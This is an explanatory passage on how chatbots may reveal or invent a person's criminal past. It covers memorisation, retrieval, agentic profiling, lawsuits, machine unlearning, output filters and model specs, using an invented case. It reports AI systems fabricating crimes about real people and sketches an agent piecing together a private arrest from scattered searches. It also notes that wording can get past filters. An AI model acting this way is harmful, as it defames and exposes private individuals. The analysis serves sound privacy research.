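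The 50 features included convictions, but users avoided sensitive subjects. Participants in an earlier survey had worried most about their phone number, medical conditions and address, yet fewer than 3% of users tested their phone number or a medical condition. Most chose physical and demographic traits such as hair colour. There appears to be no published estimate of how often a commercial model reveals an ordinary person's old offence from memory, and one will be hard to get from a volunteer study if people with old offences don't test for them.

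Participants thought 87% of the answers did not violate their privacy, but 72% of participants still wanted to be able to correct or erase what the model produced about them.

### What a web search can find

A search engine answers a query by looking up the words in an index, a table prepared in advance that records which pages contain which words. Delisting changes that table, or the results drawn from it, for searches on a person's name. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to delist web addresses, according to figures Staufer cites, and it approves requests about crime more often than those about professional wrongdoing.

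If Google delists the newspaper's story for searches on "Dana Reed", a chatbot that uses another company's index could still find it, because Google's decision doesn't bind a competitor. Even with Google's index, the chatbot might search for "school break-in 2014" and the name of the town, which the delisting doesn't cover. It could also follow a link from another page or open an address that the manager pastes into the chat. The newspaper's server will normally send the page to anyone who requests it, unless the newspaper has blocked the chatbot.

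Delisting can also take a long time. In August 2025 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that Google had broken the law by continuing to show certain news articles in searches for an individual's name. A year later, the Office was asking the Federal Court to order Google to follow its recommendations (*Notice of application filed with Federal Court*, 2026).

A correction at the source may not reach the chatbot immediately either. Search engines and other services store copies of pages, called caches, so that they don't have to fetch the same page repeatedly. If the newspaper replaced Reed's name with an X on Monday, a chatbot that used last week's cached copy on Tuesday instead of the live page would still get her name. The operator may not know how old the copy is, and the user almost certainly won't.

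The risk grows when the chatbot works as an agent, meaning that the software lets the model choose a series of searches and use each result to decide on the next. Imagine that the newspaper has removed Reed's name. An agent researching her for the hiring manager might proceed like this:

1. It searches for her name and finds a profile that gives her school and the year she left.
2. It searches for the school and finds the story, which now mentions only a 15-year-old pupil.
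3. It searches for the date of the break-in and finds an old forum post about "Dana" being suspended that week.
4. It tells the manager that Reed was probably the pupil whom police arrested.

Two of the three searches don't include her name. A determined person could do the same, but it might take an afternoon, and few managers would spend that long on an applicant for a warehouse job. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the privacy risks that arise when language models collect people's scattered public traces in this way. The agent may also be wrong, since the Dana in the forum post may only have skipped a class.

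### Correcting memory and correcting the web

The two sources differ in what Reed could do about them.

| | Parametric memory | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Who can correct it? | The company that trains the model | The newspaper, the search engine or the chatbot's operator |
| How fast? | When the company next changes the weights, which may take months | Sometimes within hours, once somebody agrees to act |
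| How would Reed know? | By asking repeatedly with web search turned off, though a clean answer proves little | By checking whether the page still opens and still appears in searches |
| What might survive the correction? | Older versions of the model, and copies that people have downloaded | Copies on other sites, cached pages and other search indexes |

Retrieval is easier to correct than memory because Reed can point to a specific page, and several organisations could act on it. Correcting the model's memory depends on one company's willingness to change the model and on methods for removing facts from weights, which may not be reliable. An operator can also add a filter without correcting either source.

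Web search can hide what a model has memorized, which makes the effect of a correction hard to judge. ChatGPT falsely accused Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, of murdering two of his sons. In 2025 noyb, the privacy group behind his complaint, said that ChatGPT no longer called him a murderer now that it searched the web, but that the false information was still in the system (Dawn, 2025). If that is right, the accusation could return whenever ChatGPT answers without searching. noyb's claim is hard to verify because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model's weights.

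### How a model invents an offence

Holmen had never been accused of a crime and was not a public figure. The complaint from noyb (2025) quotes ChatGPT's answer, which said that the two boys were 7 and 10 and died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen also tried to murder his third son. Holmen's home town is in fact Trondheim and he has three sons, and noyb calls the age gap in the story "eerily similar" to the real one.

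One would expect partial memory to produce a mixture like this. A model may have learned only a few weak associations with a name, such as a country and a town, but it must still produce a complete answer, so it fills the rest with words that often follow in similar texts. Much newspaper coverage of private individuals concerns crimes and tragedies, so a profile of an unknown man from Trondheim can turn into a crime report. Similarly, a model with traces of Reed's story might combine her name and the word "arrested" with a more serious offence committed by an adult.

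That explanation is plausible for Holmen, but nobody has confirmed it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that journalists tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not reproduce the answer. They didn't have access to the full chat history, so they couldn't rule out that earlier messages had influenced the answer. noyb says that ChatGPT's function for recalling previous chats was off and that other accounts produced the same story, but it hasn't shared evidence of this.

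Partial memory can also lead a model to link a person to the right crime but in the wrong role. In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal, said that ChatGPT described him as one of the people imprisoned for it. His name would have appeared in many articles alongside words like "bribery" and "guilty", and a model can learn to associate them without learning who did what. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but later dropped the idea, mainly because of the cost, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such disputes.

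Retrieval can also cause similar errors when people share a name. In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was arranging a concert at a First Nation in Nova Scotia, but lost the booking because an AI Overview called him a sex offender. The overview had combined his biography with that of another man with the same surname, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. Every underlying page may have been accurate, since the error came from combining information about two people.

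The error took more than one attempt to correct. After MacIsaac complained publicly, searching for his name alone no longer produced an AI biography, but searching for it with a town linked to the other man still returned a summary saying that he had been "convicted of sexual assault" (*Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation*, The Globe and Mail, 2025). That summary later disappeared too. The First Nation apologised and said he would be welcome to perform there.

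MacIsaac found out because the organisers told him why they had cancelled. A hiring manager who read about another Dana Reed's robbery conviction would probably just choose someone else. If Reed did get a chance to explain, she would have to be careful, because saying "that was a different Dana Reed" could lead the manager to ask whether she has ever been arrested herself.

### Where the legal disputes stand

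MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for 1.5 million Canadian dollars, alleging that the AI Overview was defectively designed. He ended the case on 29 July without giving a reason, and no court tested his claims (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

In March 2025, noyb filed Holmen's complaint with Norway's data protection authority, based on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The group asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false answer and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. OpenAI had sent Holmen a template reply when he complained to it himself. Ireland's regulator took over as lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing.

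One issue for the regulator is whether an invented claim about a person counts as personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the answer appears fictional or factual. Holmen's full name and real home town made the story look factual, which should help him.

The two publishing companies in the Munich case have done better. On 28 May 2026, the regional court held Google directly responsible for its AI Overviews because they are Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). Google therefore could not use the legal protections that cover search engines and companies that host other people's material. The court also reasoned that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Google could be fined up to €250,000 each time it repeats the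 false claims, but the injunction is preliminary and Google has said it will appeal.

OpenAI won the case that the radio host Mark Walters brought against it in the US state of Georgia. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT generated a summary in which the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group as its chief financial officer. Walters had never held that post, and the complaint made no such accusation.

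On 19 May 2025 the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to 報新聞, the judge found that Riehl had not believed the answer and that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. The judge also found that Walters had not proved negligence by OpenAI or any harm to himself. The Taiwanese review found no report of an appeal by mid-November 2026.

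Someone in Reed's position might have a better case if a chatbot invented an offence. Riehl was summarising a document and had reasons to doubt what he read, whereas a hiring manager may have nothing to check the answer against. Losing a job would also be a clear harm. But she would have to find out what answer the manager got, prove that she lost the job because of it, and show that the chatbot's company was at fault.

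Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its AI systems had produced false claims that he had a criminal record, had abused women and had shot a man in the leg, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. The judge denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026 (Delaware Superior Court, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). The case is ongoing, and the ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

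That decision supports few further conclusions. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, covers how unusually easy Delaware makes it for a lawsuit to survive this stage. The judge even allowed Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him, a claim he said he got from the chatbot. She wrote that it was too early to rule out that the AI "can review and understand its own programming", according to Claims Journal (2026). A chatbot that invents criminal records is not a reliable source on its own design, so Starbuck will need better evidence later.

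Starbuck had previously sued Meta over similar claims and settled in August 2025, agreeing to advise the company on bias and invented answers. The Taiwanese review found no payout in any of the five disputes it examined, though the terms of settlements like this one are private.

Reed's complaint about the 2014 arrest is different, because the arrest happened. Defamation law and the GDPR's accuracy rule both push companies towards answers that match the record, and some changes that satisfy them could make her position worse. Web search seems to have stopped ChatGPT from calling Holmen a murderer, since no real page reported that he was. But a search for Reed's name could find the local paper's report of her arrest.

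## Whether machine unlearning removes a fact about a person

Suppose a test like WikiMem shows that a chatbot's model can output, from its weights alone, that police arrested the invented Dana Reed for burglary. The company that trains the model could try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The forget set is the data the model should unlearn, and the retain set is the data it must still handle well.

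Exact unlearning means deleting the forget set from the training data and training a new model from scratch. The new model can't have learned anything from Reed's story, because the story was never in its training data. But training GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, cost more than $100 million, according to *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), and no company will spend that to remove one school break-in. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model's weights for minutes or hours and aims for something close to the retrained model.

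Even exact unlearning, which here means retraining a model without Reed's story, might not stop the model from inventing a shoplifting arrest for her. Lu and colleagues give the example of a fictional author, Edward Patrick Sullivan, whose father was a radiologist. They asked which of Sullivan's books most clearly reflected his father's profession. A model trained on Sullivan's biography gave the right title, but a model retrained without it made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows".

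### How the methods lower the probability of a fact

Most approximate methods adjust the weights to make one total as small as possible:

total = F(forget set) + λ × R(retain set)

F falls as the model assigns lower probability to the forget set. R rises as the model's behavior on the retain set changes. The weight λ sets how much protecting the retain set matters relative to forgetting.

The simplest choice for F is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training:

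F = average of log p(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the beginning of a text and *y* is its continuation. For example, *x* might be "Police arrested Dana Reed for" and *y* "burglary". If the probability of "burglary" falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its logarithm falls from about −0.5 to −2.8. Training normally raises this logarithm, so lowering it increases the model's loss on the forget set.

Gradient ascent makes a model unlearn a text by lowering the log-probability the model assigns to it. Log-probability has no lower limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) tested gradient ascent on news articles and the Harry Potter books without a retain term, the part of the training objective meant to preserve what the model should keep. The models' scores fell to zero on both the forget set and the retain set.

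Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It compares the probability of the text in the changed model with its probability in the original:

F = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log [p_new(*y* | *x*) ÷ p_old(*y* | *x*)])

The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the push weakens. If β is 1, NPO's push starts out as strong as gradient ascent's, but is about 2% as strong once "burglary" is a hundredth as probable as it was in the original model.

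Representation-based methods work on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes between reading the input and producing a word. One of them, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), minimises this total:

‖a_new(forget text) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × ‖a_new(retain text) − a_old(retain text)‖²

Here *a* stands for the activations, *u* is a random direction, *c* sets its size and α plays the same role as λ above. The first term pushes the activations for text about Reed's arrest towards noise, which the later parts of the network can't use. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were. The method in *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pushes the activations away from their original direction instead of towards noise. It also removes the parts of each weight change that are most likely to disrupt how the model handles the retain set.

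Lu and colleagues object to methods that only make the forget set less probable. One collapsed model in their tests answered the question about Sullivan with "keen keen keen keen", which scored better on gradient ascent's measure than the retrained model's fluent wrong answer. They also found that retrained models still give many forgotten sentences a fairly high probability, because other data makes those sentences plausible. Burglary is a common reason for arresting a teenager, so a model that had never seen Reed's story might still guess it sometimes. A model that guesses burglary for everyone except Dana Reed has suppressed the answer too much, and anyone who noticed the exception could infer something from it.

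Some methods train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the data it is supposed to forget. Lu and colleagues point out that this can make it obvious who asked to be forgotten.

### What belongs in Dana Reed's forget set

These methods all require somebody to sort the texts first. That is easy when the forget set is a book, but much harder when it covers one event in a person's life. The table adds some invented texts to Reed's invented case.

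| Text | Forget or retain? | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The local paper's 2014 story | Forget | Other sites may have copied only part of it |
| Forum posts that retell the story | Forget | Some mention "the Reed girl" or give no name |
| A Spanish translation on another news site | Forget | A search for the English wording will miss it |
| A report on the trial of an 18-year-old arrested with Reed, which names them both | Both | His adult conviction may be a matter of public interest |
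| A history of the school that mentions the break-in but not Reed | Retain | Together with her school and age, it may still point to her |
| Pages about her job in logistics | Retain | They contain the same name as the forget set |

The report on Reed's co-defendant shows the problem most clearly because it covers both his conviction and her arrest. If engineers put the whole report in the forget set, the model may lose both facts. If they leave it out, the model still has a second source for the arrest. They could put the sentences about Reed in the forget set and an edited report without her name in the retain set, but somebody would have to do that by hand or check a program's work.

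The paraphrases matter because a method can succeed on one wording and fail on another. Di Gennaro and colleagues designed a method called margin self-correction (MASC), which compares each word of a forgotten text with the likeliest alternatives at that point. It lowers the original word only while that word still stands out, and training stops once few such words remain. They proved a limit on how often the resulting model can reproduce the text. If at least a share 1 − α of the *T* tokens in a continuation have a probability of no more than ρ, then

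p(whole continuation) ≤ ρ^((1 − α)*T*)

with the exponent rounded up to a whole number. For a 20-token sentence about Reed, with ρ at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the limit is 0.5^18, or about one in 262,000.

The proof is reassuring about the newspaper's exact sentence, but the hiring manager could learn the same fact from a paraphrase. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover paraphrases such as "Officers detained Dana Reed, 15, after a break-in", although MASC also reduced the recall of paraphrased facts in their experiments. The effect on translations is even less certain, since much of the testing has been in English.

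### From invented authors to the results of 2026

Two benchmarks from 2024 became standard for testing whether unlearning had worked. For TOFU, Pratyush Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200 profiles and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because no earlier training data mentions these people, researchers can produce the ideal result for comparison with little compute, by training another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors.

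MUSE, from Weijia Shi and colleagues, tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures whether a model can still recite the text it was meant to forget or answer questions about it, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. It also measures how much useful knowledge the model keeps, and how the results change when there is a lot of text to forget or requests arrive one after another.

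The early methods did badly on both. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods available in 2024 were largely ineffective on TOFU. Newer methods score much better. The table gives results from Fang and colleagues for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Forgetting | Remaining ability |
|---|---|---|
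| Before unlearning | 3.2 | 75.9 |
| Retrained without the authors | 65.5 | 73.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.2 | 50.3 |
| NPO | 73.0 | 56.8 |
| RMU | 73.6 | 70.9 |
| KUDA | 88.3 | 76.1 |

KUDA appears to beat retraining, but unlearning aims to match a retrained model, so a better score can be a warning sign. The same thing happened with the news articles: a model that had never seen them scored 33.3 on questions about them, because some answers can be guessed, while KUDA's model scored 0.3. That may suit Reed, who would be glad if the model could not even guess, but it means the model no longer behaves like one that never learned about the subject.

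TOFU is also an easier problem than Reed's. Information about TOFU's fictional authors is added in a short final round of training, from a tidy set of questions that the engineers still have. Reed's story was part of the main training data, perhaps from several sites, and the company may not know which ones.

### How a forgotten fact comes back

A model can fail a direct question and still contain the answer. Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models that anyone can download, the largest with 32 billion weights, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. They measured how far accuracy fell on direct questions and on six kinds of indirect question, then counted how many of the suppressed answers came back under various conditions.

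These are some of their results for Llama 3.1-8B, the smallest of the three models. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

| Method | Fall in accuracy, direct questions | Fall in accuracy, questions answered by elimination | Direct answers that returned with random sampling | Direct answers that returned after compression |
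|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72% | 33% | 42% | 86% |
| NPO | 72% | 31% | 49% | 82% |
| Task vector | 59% | 35% | 33% | 39% |

Indirect questions can reveal an unlearned fact because it is connected to other facts. A model that had unlearned the citizenship of a Frenchman named Louis Joseph might still place him in Europe. For one of the six unlearning methods, accuracy on questions that apply a general rule to a particular case was 55% higher after unlearning than before. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly blocks direct access to a fact and leaves its connections to other facts in place.

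A hiring manager could ask such a question without trying to get around the unlearning. Suppose the firm doesn't hire people with burglary arrests, and the manager pastes in five names and asks who is eligible. The question doesn't mention Reed's arrest, but a correct answer depends on it. Her arrest probably has fewer connections in the model than a famous person's nationality, so it may leak less through such questions. The benchmark can't show whether it does, because it excludes private information by design.

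Many tests make the model choose its most likely word every time, while chatbots normally use random sampling, which sometimes picks less likely words. Unlearning may push "burglary" from first place to third without making it rare. If the model still gave that answer 5% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 tries would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Even if each manager asks only once, Reed will apply for more than one job, so the model could be asked several times. Across the models and methods that Qian and colleagues tested, sampling brought back between 4% and 96% of the suppressed direct answers.

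Compression does the most damage to the older methods. Companies and hobbyists often store a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, a process called quantization. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, write the rounding as

Q(*w*) = Δ × round(*w* ÷ Δ)

where *w* is a weight and Δ is the gap between the values that the compressed model can store. Imagine that Δ is 0.1 and that unlearning moves one weight from 0.23 to 0.21. Both numbers round to 0.2, so compression erases the change. Unlearning methods tend to make many small changes because large ones harm the rest of the model, and small changes are the ones that rounding removes. In the tests by Di Gennaro and colleagues, a variant of NPO cut a model's score for reciting the Harry Potter books from 99.7 to zero. After compression to 4 bits per weight, which allows only 16 values,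 the score went back up to 71.3.

### Later training on other data

Companies and their customers often train a finished model further, for example for legal work or customer service. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, studied whether such training can revive private information. They taught six models to match people's names with their email addresses, using messages from the energy company Enron, and then trained the models on Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. Further training on examples that the models had generated themselves raised recall by 6 to 21 percentage points. One model went from recalling 42 out of 100 addresses to recalling 63.

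The extra training had not simply taught the model to guess better. When Li and colleagues made the same changes to a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses, its score stayed at 13. The improvement was smaller but did not disappear when the extra training mentioned none of the people in the test.

However, these memories had faded during ordinary training, and nobody had tried to remove them. When Li and colleagues used NPO to unlearn the addresses, the later training recovered almost nothing. It raised recall from 71.0% to 71.3% after moderate unlearning and left it at 32.0% after stronger unlearning. This result favours NPO, but even after stronger unlearning the model still gave about a third of the addresses when asked directly, so NPO had not removed them.

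Whether a model can recover a fact also depends on the type of fact. Work email addresses follow patterns, so a model that relearns the pattern can often rebuild a particular address. Recovery dropped sharply when the researchers paired names with random answers. Nobody can work out Reed's arrest from her name, which makes it more like the random pairs. Still, Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary later training reversed deliberate unlearning, so a company that retrains its model for a new purpose would have to check again that the fact is gone.

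### Methods that hold up better

In tests by their own designers, three unlearning methods from 2026 lost little of their effect when the model was compressed. A model treated with MASC scored 0.9 for reciting the Harry Potter books both before and after compression to 4 bits. Its score on the news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8, still far below the original model's 57.3. With KUDA, the score on the books rose from 0.05 to 1.6.

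Ranjan and colleagues addressed the rounding problem with a method called FOM-UL. It scores each layer of the network by dividing its effect on the forget set by its effect on the retain set, then changes only the layers with the highest scores. Larger changes in a few places are more likely to survive rounding than small changes everywhere. On a scale from 0 to 10, the amount that a small Llama model remembered fell from 5.8 to 1.2 after unlearning, then rose to 2.4 after 4-bit compression. The strongest earlier method also scored 2.4.

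| Method | Tests that it did well on | Tests missing from its main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| MASC | 4-bit compression | Later training, repeated sampling, indirect questions |
| KUDA | 4-bit and 8-bit compression, prompts designed to recover facts, attempts to detect the forgotten text in the training data | Later training, repeated sampling, indirect questions |
| FOM-UL | 4-bit and 8-bit compression, adversarial prompts | Later training, repeated sampling, indirect questions |

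The missing tests include repeated and indirect questions, which matter most for a chatbot on a company's own website because any user can ask them. The successes also had drawbacks. MASC lowered its model's score from 54.9 to 23.1 on the news articles it was supposed to retain, although it did much better with the books. In the adversarial test, FOM-UL still revealed forgotten content in 11.6% of attempts, compared with 16.5% for the next-best method, and its designers say they can't guarantee erasure.

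Qian and colleagues found no method that removed facts well, prevented their recovery and kept the model's abilities intact. A method called PALU came closest to the first two goals, removing 93% of the Wikidata facts from the smallest model and letting no more than 13% return. But it halved that model's score on a test of reasoning. Another method, RMU, kept 99% of the reasoning score but removed the facts poorly. None of these experiments used the large commercial models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose weights outside researchers can't change.

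### Namesakes and a queue of requests

An unlearning method doesn't distinguish one Dana Reed from another. If it makes "arrested" less likely after her name, the effect may spread to a different Dana Reed whose fraud conviction is public record, or to a civil rights lawyer of that name whose arrest at a protest is part of her biography. Adding pages about these women to the retain set should help, but the engineers would first have to know that the women exist. TOFU's retained data covers other authors and general facts, so a method can score well on it even if it fails to separate two people with the same name.

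An experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests why this may be hard. They removed dangerous biology and computer security knowledge from a model, first with unrelated Wikipedia text as the retain set and then with harmless text on neighbouring subjects. With the neighbouring text, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell to 51.9 with RMU and 54.5 with KUDA, compared with about 57 for both with the Wikipedia text. Two people with the same name and similar news coverage are even more alike than the subjects in that experiment. Research that Li and colleagues cite also found that changing one set of personal records can affect how a model handles related ones.

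Requests would also arrive constantly. On one powerful processor, MASC took 88 seconds to unlearn 20 TOFU authors from a model with 7 billion weights, while other methods took 5 to 16 minutes. Google gets about 47,000 delisting requests a month. Handling that many unlearning requests separately, at 88 seconds each, would take the same processor 48 days. A large company could easily afford this for a model of that size, and it could handle many requests in one batch.

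Harm to the model may be a bigger problem than the computing bill. As the number of forgotten authors rose from 2 to 20, a model's remaining ability fell from 64.1 to 56.8 after NPO but stayed at about 76 after KUDA. Twenty people in one batch is still far fewer than thousands every month. Somebody would also have to sort the texts for each person and check that earlier removals still held after the latest one.

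### Weights that people have already downloaded

If the company has published its model's weights, unlearning can only produce a new version. The company can't recall the old one, so anyone who downloaded it can keep using it. The new version may even draw attention to Reed, because someone with both could compare the two versions' answers about her.

Publishing a model's weights also changes which kinds of recovery matter. A company that runs its own chatbot can test the compressed version that the public will use, and it decides who may train the model further. Once the weights are public, anyone can compress or retrain the model on their own computer, and nobody will check whether Reed's arrest has come back.

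### Removing the story before the next training run

Companies regularly train new models, and they can do exact unlearning at that point for little extra cost. Before training starts, the company could search its data for Reed's name near words such as "arrested", or near the name of her school, and remove what it finds. The next model would then have no story to memorize, so compressing the model or asking it clever questions could not recover the story.

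The search has the same difficulties as writing a forget set. Deleting every page that contains "Dana Reed" would also remove the lawyer's biography, while deleting only the newspaper's page would leave the forum posts. Replacing her name with a neutral phrase such as "a pupil" is often better, because the model can still learn that the break-in happened and how the school responded. Even a filter that misses some copies can help, because repetition makes a model more likely to memorize a story.

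Developers sometimes train new models on text that older models wrote. Unless the filter also covers that text, an old model's answers about Reed could pass the arrest on to the new model. The filter also needs a list of the people and events to remove. That list, like a court's notices of newly sealed cases, would be very damaging if it leaked.

Reed would have to wait for the new model, and the company might keep the old one available for months afterwards. In the meantime, the company could use approximate unlearning or block the answer.

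### Why a web search still finds it

All these methods change only what a model can state from memory. Even a model retrained from scratch on data with no mention of Reed could report her arrest if a web search fetched the newspaper's page.

Engineers could hardly solve this by unlearning more, because a model that could not summarise a news story about a teenager's arrest would be of little use to journalists, lawyers and youth workers. A representation-based method might make the model garble a fetched page that closely resembles the forget set, but an operator could not rely on that, and the manager would still have a link to the original story.

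## Withholding without erasing: filters, refusals and hard cases

An operator that can't remove the arrest of Dana Reed, an invented person, from its model or the web can still keep it out of its chatbot's answers. Withholding costs much less than unlearning, and the operator can reverse a mistake the same day. But withholding can also draw attention to what the operator is trying to hide.

### Four ways to keep a fact out of an answer

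| Measure | What happens | How it could fail Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name | Software stops any answer that contains "Dana Reed" | It affects every other Dana Reed and misses "the Reed girl" |
| Filtering by content | Software checks each draft answer for a named person's youthful misconduct | A draft that leaves out her age looks like one about an adult |
| Excluding pages from retrieval | Software drops the newspaper's story before the model receives it | Another site has a copy, or the model can state the arrest from memory |
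| Training or instructing the model to use judgement | The model weighs the question and the circumstances | The same question can get different answers |

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". Its answer broke off where the name should have come, and an error message appeared. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had wrongly called a criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented an accusation of sexual harassment. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. The company said much less about the other names, but blocking them would have been a quick way to stop false stories.

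A name block works without interpreting the text, so it is fast and hard to get around by arguing with the model. Blocking Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the story about him, but also from helping any other Brian Hood with his CV. The block on David Mayer's name made people curious, and they traded theories online about who he was and why OpenAI might be protecting him. If an operator blocked Reed's name, even a manager who had never wondered about her past would probably become curious about it.

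A content filter is more selective. A second program, often another language model, checks the draft answer for a combination such as a private person's name, an offence and an age under 18. If it finds all three, it removes the sentence or requests a new draft. This would not affect answers about the other Dana Reeds. But if the draft mentions only "an arrest for burglary", the filter must look up when the arrest happened and how old she was. The operator also has to check the list of sources under the answer, where the newspaper's headline could reveal what the filter removed.

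The filter must first recognise that a word is somebody's name, which is harder when the name resembles another word. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, is one letter away from adamite, a mineral. They put the names into two-sentence passages that would make sense whether or not the word referred to a person, and tested 12 models on them. GPT-5 recognised 97% of popular American first names but only 72% of the ambiguous names and 12% of those resembling minerals. A model could also recognise a name in one passage and miss it in another.

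Pham and colleagues tested the published prompts behind Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude without exposing personal details. When the user's message included a request to keep an unusual name exactly as written, the share of summaries that leaked an ambiguous name rose from 4% to 18%. A manager who typed "make sure you spell the name right" might accidentally weaken a filter in the same way.

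The experiment used artificial passages, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so today's models probably miss fewer names. Human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a set of names that models often got wrong. The experiment also doesn't show whether a filter can distinguish between two people called Dana Reed, which matters more to someone with a common name. But it gives reason to expect that a content filter would protect some people less than others simply because of how their surnames are spelled.

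Page exclusion works earlier, before the model receives the search results. The operator's software drops pages that are on a list or fit a description such as "names a child as a suspect". The model can't quote a page it never received, however the manager words the question. But a list of addresses misses copies of a page at other addresses, and a broad description also hides the page from a historian of school break-ins. The software could drop the page only when the question is about a person, but an agent that searches for the school and the date would get around that.

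The last measure relies on the model's judgement. The operator either adds a written rule to the model's input in every conversation or trains the model on examples of good and bad answers. Only this measure can take account of the whole situation, including why the user is asking and how long ago the event happened. It is also the least predictable, because the model's output varies and a persistent user may find a wording that gets past the rule. An operator would do best to combine judgement with page exclusion, use a content filter to catch mistakes, and save name blocks for emergencies, such as a false murder accusation that the other measures fail to stop.

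### The published rules on private people

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, says a model must refuse to reveal a person's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". Whether a detail counts as private or sensitive "depends in part on context". For public figures, a model should be able to give information that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure".

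OpenAI's examples in that section are about contact details. A model should give out the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number. It should also list local estate agents on request, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. None of the examples involves an arrest. The rule is broad enough to cover Reed's arrest, but a model that learned mainly from questions about phone numbers might not apply it to a newspaper story.

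The privacy rule is a "root" rule. The December 2025 edition, as reposted on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, defines root rules as those that neither developers nor users can override. So a company that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's models could not switch the rule off with an instruction, at least if the model behaved as OpenAI intends.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced that edition with one organised around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. He also noticed that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root rules now emphasises "exposing private personal information". He disliked this change because it comes at the expense of preventing physical harm.

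Two of the Model Spec's five values conflict in Reed's case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, while care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The manager can appeal to the first value and Reed to the second. OpenAI also admits that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes as a warning to businesses.

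Anthropic's usage policy sets rules for the people and companies that use its models. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the policy bans violating privacy rights under applicable law and gives "sharing personal information without consent" as an example. Another clause, in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations*, lists non-public contact details, health data and biometric data as examples of private information. That clause doesn't mention criminal records, and a story on a newspaper's website is public.

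Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how Claude should behave, and the company calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh privacy among other values, so whether it mentions Reed's arrest depends on how it weighs her privacy against the manager's wish to know.

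Reed probably couldn't enforce either company's document in court, and each company can rewrite its own at any time. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* warns that, without clear regulation, the public depends largely on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily.

### Who tells whom

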